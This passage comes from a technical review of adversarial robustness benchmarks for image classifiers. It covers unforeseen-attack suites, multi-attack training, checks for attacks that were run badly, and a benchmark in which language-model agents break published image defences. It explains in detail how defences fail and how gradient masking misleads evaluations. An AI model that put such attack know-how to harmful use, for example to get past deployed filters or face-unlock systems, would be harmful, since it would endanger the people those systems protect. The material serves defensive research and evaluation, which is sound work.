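| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L∞ budget 8 and L2 budget 2,400 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

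Raising the L∞ perturbation budget used in training from 4 to 16 increased the L∞ score from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the score on unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. A designer who tested only on L∞ attacks would have chosen the network that scored lower on unforeseen attacks.

Part of the rise in the L∞ score comes from the formula, which includes budgets up to 32, even for a network trained only at 4. The fall in mUAR seems to come mostly from fitting L∞ changes too closely. The network trained at 16 also makes more mistakes on unaltered photographs, which could lower its mUAR, but the L2-trained network loses nearly as much accuracy on them and its mUAR is 13 points higher.

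Even at a budget of 32, L∞ training still more than doubled mUAR compared with an undefended network. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice the computation of L2 training but barely improved mUAR, which reached 50.9 at best. Networks trained against a particular attack type scored much higher on that type, above 80 and often above 90.

Some methods helped without any adversarial training. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits, raised one network's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly increased its accuracy without an attack, from 94.2% to 95.1%. But the network's score against the JPEG attack stayed at 1.8.

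### Nineteen attacks

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023) expanded the benchmark to 19 attack types outside the Lp norms and moved to the full thousand classes of ImageNet. The new score is the mean accuracy under eight core attacks at a medium strength. These include Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor from the earlier version, as well as new attacks such as Wood, which overlays rings like those in timber, and Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons. Designers can use the other 11 attacks to tune their defences.

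The last column below is the network's accuracy under whichever of the eight attacks hurts it most.

| Network | Without attack | L∞, 4/255 | Mean of the eight | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on L∞ | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, trained on L2 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
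| ViT-base, trained on L∞ | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that robustness to unforeseen attacks is distinct from Lp robustness. The clearest case is ConvNeXt-V2-large, which has no measurable L∞ robustness but a mean score nearly twice that of the L∞-trained ResNet-50. It is also a much newer and larger network, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The three ResNet-50 rows do isolate it. Both kinds of adversarial training help, L2 training helps more, and either lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs by at least 20 points.

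The mean hides large differences between attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large is 39.1% accurate against Elastic and 0.0% accurate against JPEG, and an attacker who can use both will use JPEG. The ranking also depends on which eight attacks are included. DINOv2, a network trained without labels, leads the L∞-trained ViT-base by 27.7 to 25.8, but without Kaleidoscope, ViT-base leads by 28.3 to 25.1.

### Averages and worst cases

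MultiRobustBench, by Dai and colleagues, focuses on the difference between average and worst-case results. Its nine attack types are L1, L2 and L∞ changes, two attacks on JPEG data, two kinds of warping (Elastic and a pixel-by-pixel version called StAdv), a recolouring attack (ReColor), and an attack limited by LPIPS. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look by comparing how a trained network represents them. Each attack type runs at 20 strengths on CIFAR-10, for a total of 180 settings.

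The framework gives each designer a knowledge set, the attacks the designer could use while building the defence. With full knowledge, this set matches the attacks in the test. With partial knowledge it contains some of them, and with no knowledge it contains none. All 16 models were built with partial or no knowledge. The model with the best average was trained on less than 9% of the settings.

The main measure, the competitiveness ratio, resembles UAR. For each setting, it is the model's accuracy divided by that of an 18-layer network trained on exactly the attack used in that setting, multiplied by 100. One ranking uses the mean ratio across settings and the other uses the lowest.

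A network trained with extra data on L1, L2 and L∞ changes had the best mean, 67.76, and classified 88.87% of unaltered images correctly. The best worst-case ratio was only 3.30, for a network trained on LPIPS-limited changes, which classified 72.47% of unaltered images correctly.

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a program that always answers "cat" is right on 10% of images whatever the attacker does. Its competitiveness ratio could never fall below 10, because the specialist network can't be more than 100% accurate. Every model on the leaderboard falls below 10 at its weakest setting, which is what Dai and colleagues mean by "worse than random guessing". The accuracy behind the 3.30 ratio is lower still. If the specialist scored 50% at that setting, the model scored 1.65%.

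A single setting out of 180 decides the worst-case result, and some settings are extreme. The L∞ range goes up to 25.5/255, more than three times the usual budget, and the L2 range goes up to 2.5, five times the usual. None of the models was trained for changes that large, so the worst-case ranking can't show how well a model does at the budgets it was designed for.

A later experiment suggests that extreme settings are not the main reason defences fail on unfamiliar attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) tested CIFAR-10 networks on 12 attack types at ordinary strengths. A network trained only on L2 changes was 70.02% accurate under L2 attack and 0.79% accurate under StAdv. One trained only on L∞ changes was 50.98% accurate under L∞ attack and 6.34% accurate under StAdv. Under StAdv, both did worse than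 the 10% they would have scored by always guessing the same class. The first network classified 0.10% of images correctly under all 12 attacks, and the second 1.31%.

MultiRobustBench also casts doubt on whether the L∞ gains from extra training data seen on RobustBench would extend to other attack types. When Dai and colleagues added a million synthetic images to LPIPS-based training, the mean ratio rose to 69.14, higher than any model on the leaderboard, but the worst case hardly changed. The extra data helped against most attack types, but the worst-case ratios fell markedly for warping (StAdv) and recolouring (ReColor). Longer training also raised the mean but lowered the worst case.

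### Twenty-three perturbations, three attack types

*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a large benchmark from August 2025, reaches more optimistic conclusions, mostly because it tests different things. It compares 40 pre-trained networks, each adapted to six small image datasets using two versions of adversarial training and three amounts of retraining. This produces 1,440 trained models and 7,200 measurements, and the paper counts 23 types of perturbation.

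Twelve of the benchmark's 23 tests are the four algorithms in AutoAttack, each run in three Lp norms. The other 11 are forms of ordinary damage, such as blur, snow and compression, applied without any search for the worst case. The benchmark therefore contains only three attack types. Every model was trained on one of them, an L∞ change of 4/255, so only the L1 and L2 attacks test robustness to a new type.

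On two of the six collections, the best models stayed above 80% accuracy in every category. The best model overall, a large convolutional network with ordinary supervised pre-training, averaged 66% across all collections and categories, including unaltered pictures. Larger networks did better throughout, whereas in MultiRobustBench smaller ones usually had better ratios. The two studies used different training as well as different attacks, so the warping and recolouring attacks may not explain all of the disagreement.

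*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also reports that results in the different categories are strongly related, with a mean rank correlation of about 0.8. This does not show that robustness generalises, because the calculation drops the sign of each correlation before averaging, so a strict trade-off between two categories would also count as a strong relationship. Even a positive correlation would show only that the same models tend to rank highly in both categories, and all of them could still do badly in one.

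### Training on many attacks at once

If robustness to one attack type doesn't carry over to others, a designer can train on more types. The simplest method makes an adversarial version of every training image with every attack, so the computation grows with the number of attacks. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, trained on 21 attack types but used only one per training step.

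They first showed why training on the attacks one after another fails. They took a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ attacks, retrained it briefly on each attack type in turn, and recorded how accuracy under every attack changed. Retraining on an Lp attack improved accuracy under most of the other attacks, but retraining on most of the others reduced Lp robustness. The total loss in accuracy across all pairs of attacks was larger than the total gain.

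CAS chooses between attacks as a gambler would choose between slot machines. It favours attacks that have recently brought the largest improvements, counting side effects on the other attacks, and adds a bonus for attacks it has rarely tried. The table gives CIFAR-10 results after ten passes through the data, but the times are averages over three collections.

| Method | Without attack | Mean of three Lp attacks | Mean of 18 other attacks | Time in seconds |
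|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 82.90 | 31.13 | 35.88 | – |
| One attack at random per step | 84.62 | 53.81 | 49.00 | 2,387 |
| All attacks at every step, with conflicts between them reduced | 84.44 | 53.78 | 50.36 | 47,824 |
| CAS | 85.26 | 52.91 | 50.67 | 2,408 |

Training against many attacks did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images here. Accuracy was about two points higher with CAS than in the L∞-trained starting network, and it also rose with the other two methods. The evidence that CAS is better than picking attacks at random is weak, since their overall robust scores were 51.79 and 51.41, and each varied by about 0.4 between runs. Both methods took about a twentieth of the time needed to use every attack at every step, so most of the time saved comes from using one attack at a time, however the designer picks it.

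All 21 test attacks were also used in training, so these results don't measure robustness to unforeseen attacks. They are also averages, and a model with an average accuracy of 50% could classify very few images correctly under all 21 attacks. As Wang and colleagues added attack types, the overall mean rose steadily while Lp robustness fell slightly. Tramèr and Boneh proved that some loss is unavoidable for certain data, but on CIFAR-10 the loss was small.

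### Changed labels and incomparable budgets

One objection to broad test suites is that a strong enough distortion changes what the picture shows, so the model's "error" may be correct. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that even in L∞ at 8/255, about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their label, and MultiRobustBench goes up to three times that budget.

The benchmarks choose attack strengths in different ways. Kang and colleagues stop raising the budget when the images start to confuse people, or when even a specialist network falls below 25% accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a study with human viewers to check that medium-strength attacks preserve what the images show, which makes the medium-strength results the easiest to trust.

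Dividing by a specialist's accuracy also helps, because images that no longer match their labels lower both networks' accuracy. But the specialist trains on distorted images with their original labels, so it may learn to give the old label to a picture that now shows something else. That would raise the specialist's accuracy and make every other network look worse than it is.

An attack that visibly distorts an image can still be useful to the attacker. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter may not mind if it looks odd, as long as people can still tell what it shows.

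Budgets are also hard to compare across attack types, because no single unit measures both a warp and a change of colour. An L∞ change of 8/255, for example, can't be directly compared in size with a StAdv warp of 0.05. The benchmarks instead use how hard each change is for networks. Kang and colleagues choose budgets at which networks specialised in the different attack types have similar accuracy. Wang and colleagues adjust the budgets for their non-Lp attacks until the starting network scores between 20% and 60% on most of them.

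Dividing a network's accuracy under an attack by that of specialists trained against it makes the scores easier to average but changes what they mean. If specialists reach 80% against JPEG and 50% against warping, a network that scores 48% and 30% gets the same ratio, 60%, for both, even though it fails more often on warped pictures. The measured difficulty of an attack also depends on current training methods, so even a mild warp will seem strong if researchers have put less work into resisting warps.

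So a claim that warping is "harder" than recolouring doesn't mean much, and neither do small differences in an average over attack types. Comparing two networks under the same attack at the same budget avoids this problem. For example, the finding that L2 training beats L∞ training on ImageNet-UA holds across a wide range of training budgets.

### Every suite is a list

A designer can still fit a defence to a suite of eight or 19 attack types, even though it is longer than the usual list. Kang and colleagues say their attacks are not exhaustive and asked people not to train on them when using the benchmark. Wang and colleagues now openly train on 17 attacks from the ImageNet-UA suite. They don't claim to test on unforeseen attacks, but a network trained their way could no longer get a meaningful score on the original test.

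The 19 attacks in the 2023 suite are also similar, because they all use PGD to adjust hidden settings, such as the brightness of snowflakes, within an Lp limit on those settings. This makes them fast and easy to run on any set of images, but it rules out attacks that need physical objects or a brute-force search. Since PGD relies on gradients, a defence that masks them could defeat all 19 attacks, so Kaufmann and colleagues require defences to let the attacker compute gradients.

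As with Lp tests, failing a suite is much more informative than passing it. If a network is claimed to be generally robust but scores 0.79% under StAdv, the claim is false, however arbitrary the choice of StAdv was. A wider suite is more likely to expose a false claim.

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, accept that no list will ever be complete. They think a single model is unlikely to withstand every present and future attack type, so they ask designers to plan for updates. Under their definition, a resilient defence does four things:

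- It stays robust to attacks it has already met.
- It keeps some robustness to a new attack.
- It recovers within a short, stated time after the new attack appears.
- It remains accurate on unaltered images throughout.

In the hardest version of the problem, the defender sees only the attacker's images, without correct labels or clean originals. There may be few of these images, and the attacker can plant misleading ones to spoil the update. Dai, Xiang and colleagues therefore also propose an easier version, in which the defender learns how the new attack works and can run it on the original training images. This version applies when researchers publish an attack or a company's own security team discovers one.

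### Adding attacks one at a time

In their 2025 experiment, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tried the easier version on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on L2 changes, then introduced StAdv, L∞ and ReColor in turn, retraining it briefly after each. They also added a penalty to the training loss when an attack moved the network's class scores far from their values on the clean image.

The reason for the penalty is a bound on how much two attacks can differ. Let d₁(x) and d₂(x) be the furthest that each attack can move the class scores for image x, and let M cap how fast the loss changes as the scores move. Then, for a sample of n images and with high probability,

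$$L_1 - L_2 \;\le\; \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i)+d_2(x_i)\big) + \text{sampling error}$$

If neither attack can change the scores much, the losses under both must stay close to the loss on clean images, and therefore close to each other. But the designer can directly reduce these differences only for attacks that are already known. Experiments are needed to find out whether the penalty also keeps the scores stable under an unforeseen attack.

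The table shows the networks after all four attacks had appeared, except for those in the first two rows, which trained only on L2. The hours are totals for all rounds.

| Training | Without attack | Images that survive all four attacks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 only | 91.17 | 1.24 | 8.7 |
| L2 only, with the penalty | 89.43 | 31.27 | 17.2 |
| Retrain on the newest attack only | 90.41 | 2.49 | 16.1 |
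| Retrain on the worst known attack for each image | 83.64 | 36.02 | 26.8 |
| Retrain on a mix of known attacks, with the penalty | 87.62 | 34.92 | 26.9 |
| Start again with all four, worst attack for each image | 84.30 | 37.44 | 61.1 |
| Start again with all four, one attack at random per batch | 86.32 | 30.76 | 13.2 |

Retraining only on the newest attack barely helped, because the network lost its robustness to earlier attacks. Accuracy under StAdv rose to 54.5% when StAdv was the newest attack, fell to 11.17% after the L∞ round and ended at 3.93%.

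Before any new attack had appeared, the penalty raised accuracy under StAdv from 2.08% to 48.23% while lowering accuracy on unaltered images by less than two points. This is the best evidence here that a defence can gain robustness to an attack type it never trained on. But a similar network with half as strong a penalty reached only 17.44% under StAdv, and the penalty made little difference against Snow and Kaleidoscope. In the wider test with 12 attack types, the best variant, which used random noise for the penalty, classified 8.36% of images correctly under every attack, still less than always guessing the same class would achieve. It also lowered accuracy by over seven points on unaltered images and ten points under L∞ attack.

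Most of the final robustness in the penalty method came from that first stage. Three rounds of retraining raised the share of images that survive all four attacks only from 31.27% to 34.92%. Along the way, the share fell to 15.29% after the StAdv round, because accuracy under L∞ changes had dropped from 34.00% to 15.36%. L∞ still counted as an unknown attack at that point, so an operator following this procedure would not have known that closing one weakness had made another much worse.

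The penalty method's advantage over retraining on the worst known attack for each image is a faster final update, which took 3.4 hours rather than 8.5. The two methods took almost the same total time. The penalty method was also four points more accurate on unaltered images, but its worst-case robustness was one point lower. On CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch on all the attacks gave better results than retraining.

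A fast update helps only after somebody has noticed the attack and worked out how it was done. A social media filter can recover from letting a few banned pictures through in the meantime, but for a system that uses faces to unlock accounts, one successful impersonation may be enough to cause serious harm.

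## Checking whether the attacks were run properly

A suite of 19 attack types is no more reliable than a single L∞ test if the evaluator runs the attacks badly. The surest way to detect this is to build a better attack, but that takes expertise and a lot of time. Several groups have therefore looked for quicker and easier ways to check the evaluation itself.

### Results that can't be right

Some robustness results are impossible whatever the model. Let S(ε) be all the images an attacker can make from a picture with budget ε. A larger budget permits everything a smaller one does, so

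$$\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2 \;\Longrightarrow\; S(\varepsilon_1)\subseteq S(\varepsilon_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{true robust accuracy at } \varepsilon_2 \le \text{true robust accuracy at } \varepsilon_1$$

If measured accuracy rises as the budget grows, the attack must have missed adversarial examples at the larger budget. An evaluator can conclude this without knowing the true accuracy. The most informative checks in the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues use this kind of reasoning.

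A many-step attack such as PGD should do at least as well as a single-step attack such as FGSM. If it does worse, something is wrong with the PGD run, perhaps its step size. If doubling the number of steps still lowers accuracy, the evaluator stopped too early. The guide mentions one case that needed a million steps.

An attack with an unlimited budget should reduce the model's accuracy to zero, because it can replace the picture with one of something else. If the model still scores 40%, the attack isn't working. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ change of 0.2, or 51/255, already makes most pictures unrecognisable, so the model should do no better than random guessing. The guide recommends plotting accuracy against budget and extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero.

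Attacks that use gradients should do at least as well as attacks that don't, because someone who knows everything about a model can do whatever someone who sees only its outputs can do. If a gradient-free attack succeeds on images where the gradient-based one failed, the defence is probably masking its gradients. AutoAttack automates this comparison with its warning about Square Attack. However, the failure of a gradient-free attack doesn't rule out masking, since randomised defences often stop those attacks as well.

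Evaluators can also switch off part of the defence. If randomness is supposed to protect the model, an attack should succeed once the random choices are fixed. If the attack still fails, something else is stopping it, possibly a bug.

SABRE's published results on speech and at a budget of 0.5 had broken these rules before anyone attacked the defence.

Passing the checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. Carlini and colleagues describe their list as neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, and they note that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues does not satisfy them all. They included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in some real evaluation, and they warn readers not to follow the list mechanically.

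### Six indicators of failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) say in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that researchers mostly neglected this advice because it is hard to apply systematically. They turned parts of it into six measurements that software can take while an attack runs.

| Indicator | When it triggers |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error |
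| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points extremely close to the image |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later image that fails |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the substitute model used for the attack but not the defended model |
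| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change |

Silent success is a programming fault in which an attack finds a working adversarial example, keeps searching, and then reports failure because the final image is classified correctly. Pintor and colleagues were the first to describe it, and they found it in the PGD code of the four most used attack libraries. The fix is to keep the best image from the search instead of the last one.

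They tried the indicators on seven defences whose original evaluations were already known to be wrong, using 100 images for each. At least one indicator triggered for every defence. They then corrected the problems and ran the attacks again.

| Defence | Original accuracy under attack | Indicators triggered | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 1% |
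| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength, a detector | 77% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 1% |
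| JPEG compression | 74% | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, a detector | 75% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 3% |

Two sound evaluations served as controls, one of an undefended network and the other of an adversarially trained network. Neither triggered any indicator, but two controls are too few to estimate how often the method raises false alarms.

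The corrected test of k-Winners-Take-All still triggered two of the indicators, which suggested that the 9% robust accuracy was too high. This is consistent with RobustBench's record of an adaptive attack that reduced the robust accuracy of another network with this defence almost to zero.

Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six newer defences, five of them from RobustBench. All six triggered the unconstrained-failure indicator, from which they conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong, because they checked only ten images per model and a single failure triggers the indicator. For the five RobustBench models, the unconstrained attack failed on two to five of the ten images. An attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search well within 8/255, and most RobustBench scores for adversarially trained networks have held up under later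 attacks. The result is a good reason to look more closely at those models, but it doesn't show that their scores are much too high.

Some of the failures that the indicators detect can't be fixed automatically. Software can add steps to an attack or keep the best image it finds, but when an attack ignores part of the defence, someone has to work out a new loss. A better attack may also exist even if no indicator triggers. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't prove that a program has none.

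### Planting an adversarial example

The indicators look for symptoms of a weak attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) instead tests the attack on a problem with a known solution. Its binarisation test changes the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then runs the defence designer's own attack to see if it finds one.

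For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Make random altered copies of the image, some well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its edge.
2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last. Train a new last layer to answer "0" for the original and the inner copies, and "1" for the copies at the edge.
3. Check that the new layer gets all of these images right. Every copy at the edge is now an adversarial example for the original image.
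4. Run the designer's attack on the new network and record whether it finds any permitted image that gets the answer "1".

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. Because the new network keeps nearly all of the old one's layers, anything in them that disrupts the attack should also disrupt it on the new network. Zimmermann and colleagues also try random guessing, with about as many guesses as the attack has steps. If guessing does just as well, the planted examples were too easy to find.

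Detectors need two versions of the test. In the ordinary version, the planted examples are images that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this version, because the detector wasn't built for the new task and may rarely reject anything. The inverted version reverses the detector's decision, so the attack must find an image the detector would normally reject. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

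Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, some of which were among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested in 2020. The original evaluations of eleven defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. The other two were a better trial of the method, because nobody yet knew whether their evaluations were sound.

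One of them was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, whose attack found the planted examples on only 4% of images. Some of the network's internal statistics had kept changing during the attack because of the evaluation code. With those fixed and the number of PGD steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted examples every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to about 1%. The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues. Its original attack found the planted examples on 26% of images in one version of the test and 63% in the other, because it targeted only the classifier. An attack on both the classifier and the detector found them on 99% of images and cut robust accuracy from 99% to under 12%.

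In one of the two evaluations that wrongly passed, the attack itself worked, but the designers had aimed it away from the model's predicted label rather than the true one. When the model was already wrong, the attack could correct its mistake. The test can't detect this error, because the network it builds always starts with the right answer. In the other evaluation, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the planted examples were too easy to find.

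The figure of eleven out of thirteen describes how often the test detects a weak evaluation. This is a good result, though the sample is small and every defence in it assumed an L∞ attacker. Eleven of the defences were in the study because someone had already broken them, so the figure is not an estimate of how many published evaluations are weak.

Failing the test doesn't refute a defence. Four of the improved attacks also failed it, even though they had broken their targets. Zimmermann and colleagues compare an evaluation to a mathematical proof. A reader who finds a mistake in a proof has shown that nobody should rely on it, and doesn't have to prove the theorem false. They argue that people should treat a defence as not robust until its evaluation holds up. At present, critics of a defence usually have to produce the adversarial examples themselves.

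### One attack in several libraries

A defence's designer can choose a good attack and still use a poor implementation of it. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) collected 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks from six public libraries and the attacks' own designers. They ran them on five CIFAR-10 networks, and the more promising ones on four ImageNet networks. They allowed each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps.

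Their optimality score covers all budgets at once. As the budget grows, accuracy falls from its clean value, ρ, towards zero, and a better attack makes it fall sooner. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest successful change that any of the implementations found, and use these to draw the curve of an ideal attack. If A is the area under the tested attack's curve, A* the area under the ideal one, and ε₀ the budget at which the ideal attack brings accuracy to zero, then

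$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Suppose ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10 units, so ρε₀ is 9. If the ideal attack leaves an area of 3 and the tested attack leaves 4.5, the score is (9 − 4.5) / (9 − 3), or 75%. An attack that never succeeds scores zero. The ideal attack only combines the best results of the tested attacks, so a score of 100% wouldn't prove that no smaller change could fool the model.

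No attack averaged 100% across the networks, which supports running several together. In L∞ on CIFAR-10, APGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn scored highest, at 97.6%, while FGSM scored 62.9%. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

In the L1 tests on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in a library called ART scored 26%. By default, ART starts the search from five random points instead of the original's one. The extra starts used up the 2,000 passes before ART's version could try smaller budgets.

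The figure therefore exaggerates the danger somewhat. In an ordinary test at one budget, with no cap on computation, five starts would usually make a search more thorough. The gap was also smaller in L∞, the norm most papers use, with 97.5% for the best version and 77.5% for ART's. But 20 points is still a large gap between versions of the same attack, and a paper may not mention which library the defence's designers used.

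An attack's original code can perform worse than a reimplementation. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 39.1% in L∞, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used DLR, the loss that Croce and Hein had introduced to replace it. They also found five programming errors in attack code. Some of these crash the program, which alerts the user, but a poor default setting raises the robustness score without warning.

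### Mislabelled canaries

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, proposed a check that focuses on the images rather than the strength of the attack. They keep a standard attack and look for the images on which the model is weakest, by planting some such images in the training data.

Such planted images are called canaries, a term from privacy research, where auditors add unusual records to the training data to find out how much a model reveals about them. Jung and Szyller picked 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the total, that another model placed close to the boundary between two classes. They changed each label to the runner-up class, so a cat might be labelled "dog". After adversarial training, they took the canaries that the network gave the false label and ran 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 on them, to see if a small change would bring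 back the true label.

With ordinary adversarial training, the network learned the false label for 67.4% of the canaries, or 337 images. PGD brought back the true label for 91.1% of these. It succeeded on 36.8% of the ordinary test images that the network classified correctly.

These two percentages measure different things. An ordinary attack pushes the model away from a correct answer that many similar training images support, whereas a successful canary attack corrects an error that the auditors taught the model, moving it towards the answer that the rest of the training data supports. The model may have learned the false label only in a small region around one image, so it isn't surprising that a small change restores the true one.

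The choice of canaries also matters, because images near a boundary are easier to push across it. When Jung and Szyller picked images and false labels at random in an experiment with TRADES, the recovery rate was 52.3%, compared with 64.3% for their usual method and about 39% for an ordinary attack. Random selection therefore kept about half of the usual method's advantage over an ordinary attack. The comparison is rough, because the network learned only 17.6% of the random false labels.

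They also report differences between defences that appear in the audit but not in standard scores. Recovery rates were 91.1% for ordinary adversarial training, 88.6% for a variant called MART and 64.3% for TRADES, although ordinary attack success was between 35% and 39% for all three. But TRADES had learned 98% of the false labels, so its rate covers many more images than the other two rates do. As a share of all 500 canaries, the recovery rates were 61% for ordinary adversarial training, 71% for MART and 63% for TRADES. On this measure TRADES no longer stands out, and ordinary adversarial training goes from looking the worst of the three to looking the best.

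The audit is more useful as a reminder that an average can hide very weak spots. With perturbations of at most 4/255, half the usual budget, PGD brought back the true label for 61% of the canaries the adversarially trained network had learned. For certified defences, a single successful attack inside a certified radius would have shown that a certificate was wrong, but Jung and Szyller found none. With randomised smoothing, the average certified L2 radius was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images, so the method gave weaker guarantees where the model was weaker, as it should.

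### Can an agent do the work?

Most of these checks can tell a designer that an attack is weak, but someone still has to build a stronger one. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues measured how well language-model agents could do this for image defences. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 has these results:

| Agent | Teaching versions broken | Real research code broken |
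|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The benchmark has 24 teaching versions of defences and 51 real implementations. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy to less than half of what it is on unaltered images. A sound adversarially trained network would normally survive under that rule. The highest possible score is therefore probably below 100%, and some failures to break a defence may be correct results.

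Claude Opus 4 was barely better than the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the teaching versions but broke more than twice as many real defences. In the earlier tests, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best agent on real code, but it got only 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form. It obtained gradients for 22 and successfully attacked 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have.

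These figures are from 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. The benchmark's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, cover models only up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Claudini* (2026) reports that coding agents designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Although that isn't evidence about image defences, it makes 37% look more like a minimum than an estimate of what agents can do now.

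Even the 2025 results weaken the argument that adaptive attacks take too much labour. The agents in the March tests cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Their biggest obstacle was unfamiliar and outdated code, whereas someone who has just built a defence has a working copy and can explain it. That is closer to the teaching versions, where the best combination broke 87%. It is hard to see why a designer wouldn't at least try such an agent before publishing.

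A successful attack by the agent is decisive, but the designer learns much less from a failed one. In the March 2025 tests, the agent never correctly found a way round a defence's gradients when they pointed the wrong way. Doing so is the part of an adaptive attack that takes expertise, and many human evaluations went wrong there too. A designer could first run the agent's attack through the binarisation test to find out whether a failure means anything.

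Cheap agents leave the other causes of narrow testing mostly in place. Designers still have little reason to want attacks on their own defences to succeed, though a reviewer could now run one for a few dollars. Attacking diffusion-based defences still takes thousands of gradient calculations per image, even if an agent writes the code. *AutoAdvExBench* also sets a fixed L∞ budget, so the agent never has to judge whether a warped or recoloured picture still shows the same object. An evaluator still needs to choose a limit for such changes and check it with people.

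## Attacks on vision systems in use

A benchmark should limit how much an attacker can change a picture according to what real attackers need to do, and few of them need to hide the change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by how much freedom they have.

| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Alter a given picture so slightly that nobody could notice | None that Gilmer and colleagues found compelling |
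| Alter given content in any way that preserves it | Illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Submit anything that looks genuine to a person | Walking past face-recognition cameras and guards in disguise |
| Submit anything that carries a certain message | Sending spam adverts as images |
| Submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Someone streaming a boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with the difference. Spammers often design their images from scratch, so there is no original to compare them with. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attack would fail unless the change was undetectable, and found none. A subtle change can help, for example by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't make one can usually make a visible change instead. Yet well over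 fifty defence papers had assumed an attacker who starts from a randomly chosen image and makes a small Lp change.

Those papers only occasionally mentioned a real-world example. Perhaps the most common was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since signs also blow over in the wind. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also says it is unclear how the usual threat model applies to vision systems in use. Attackers therefore have little reason to stay within the tested budget, though resisting small changes may still be a minimum requirement.

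### Phishing pages that confused a detector

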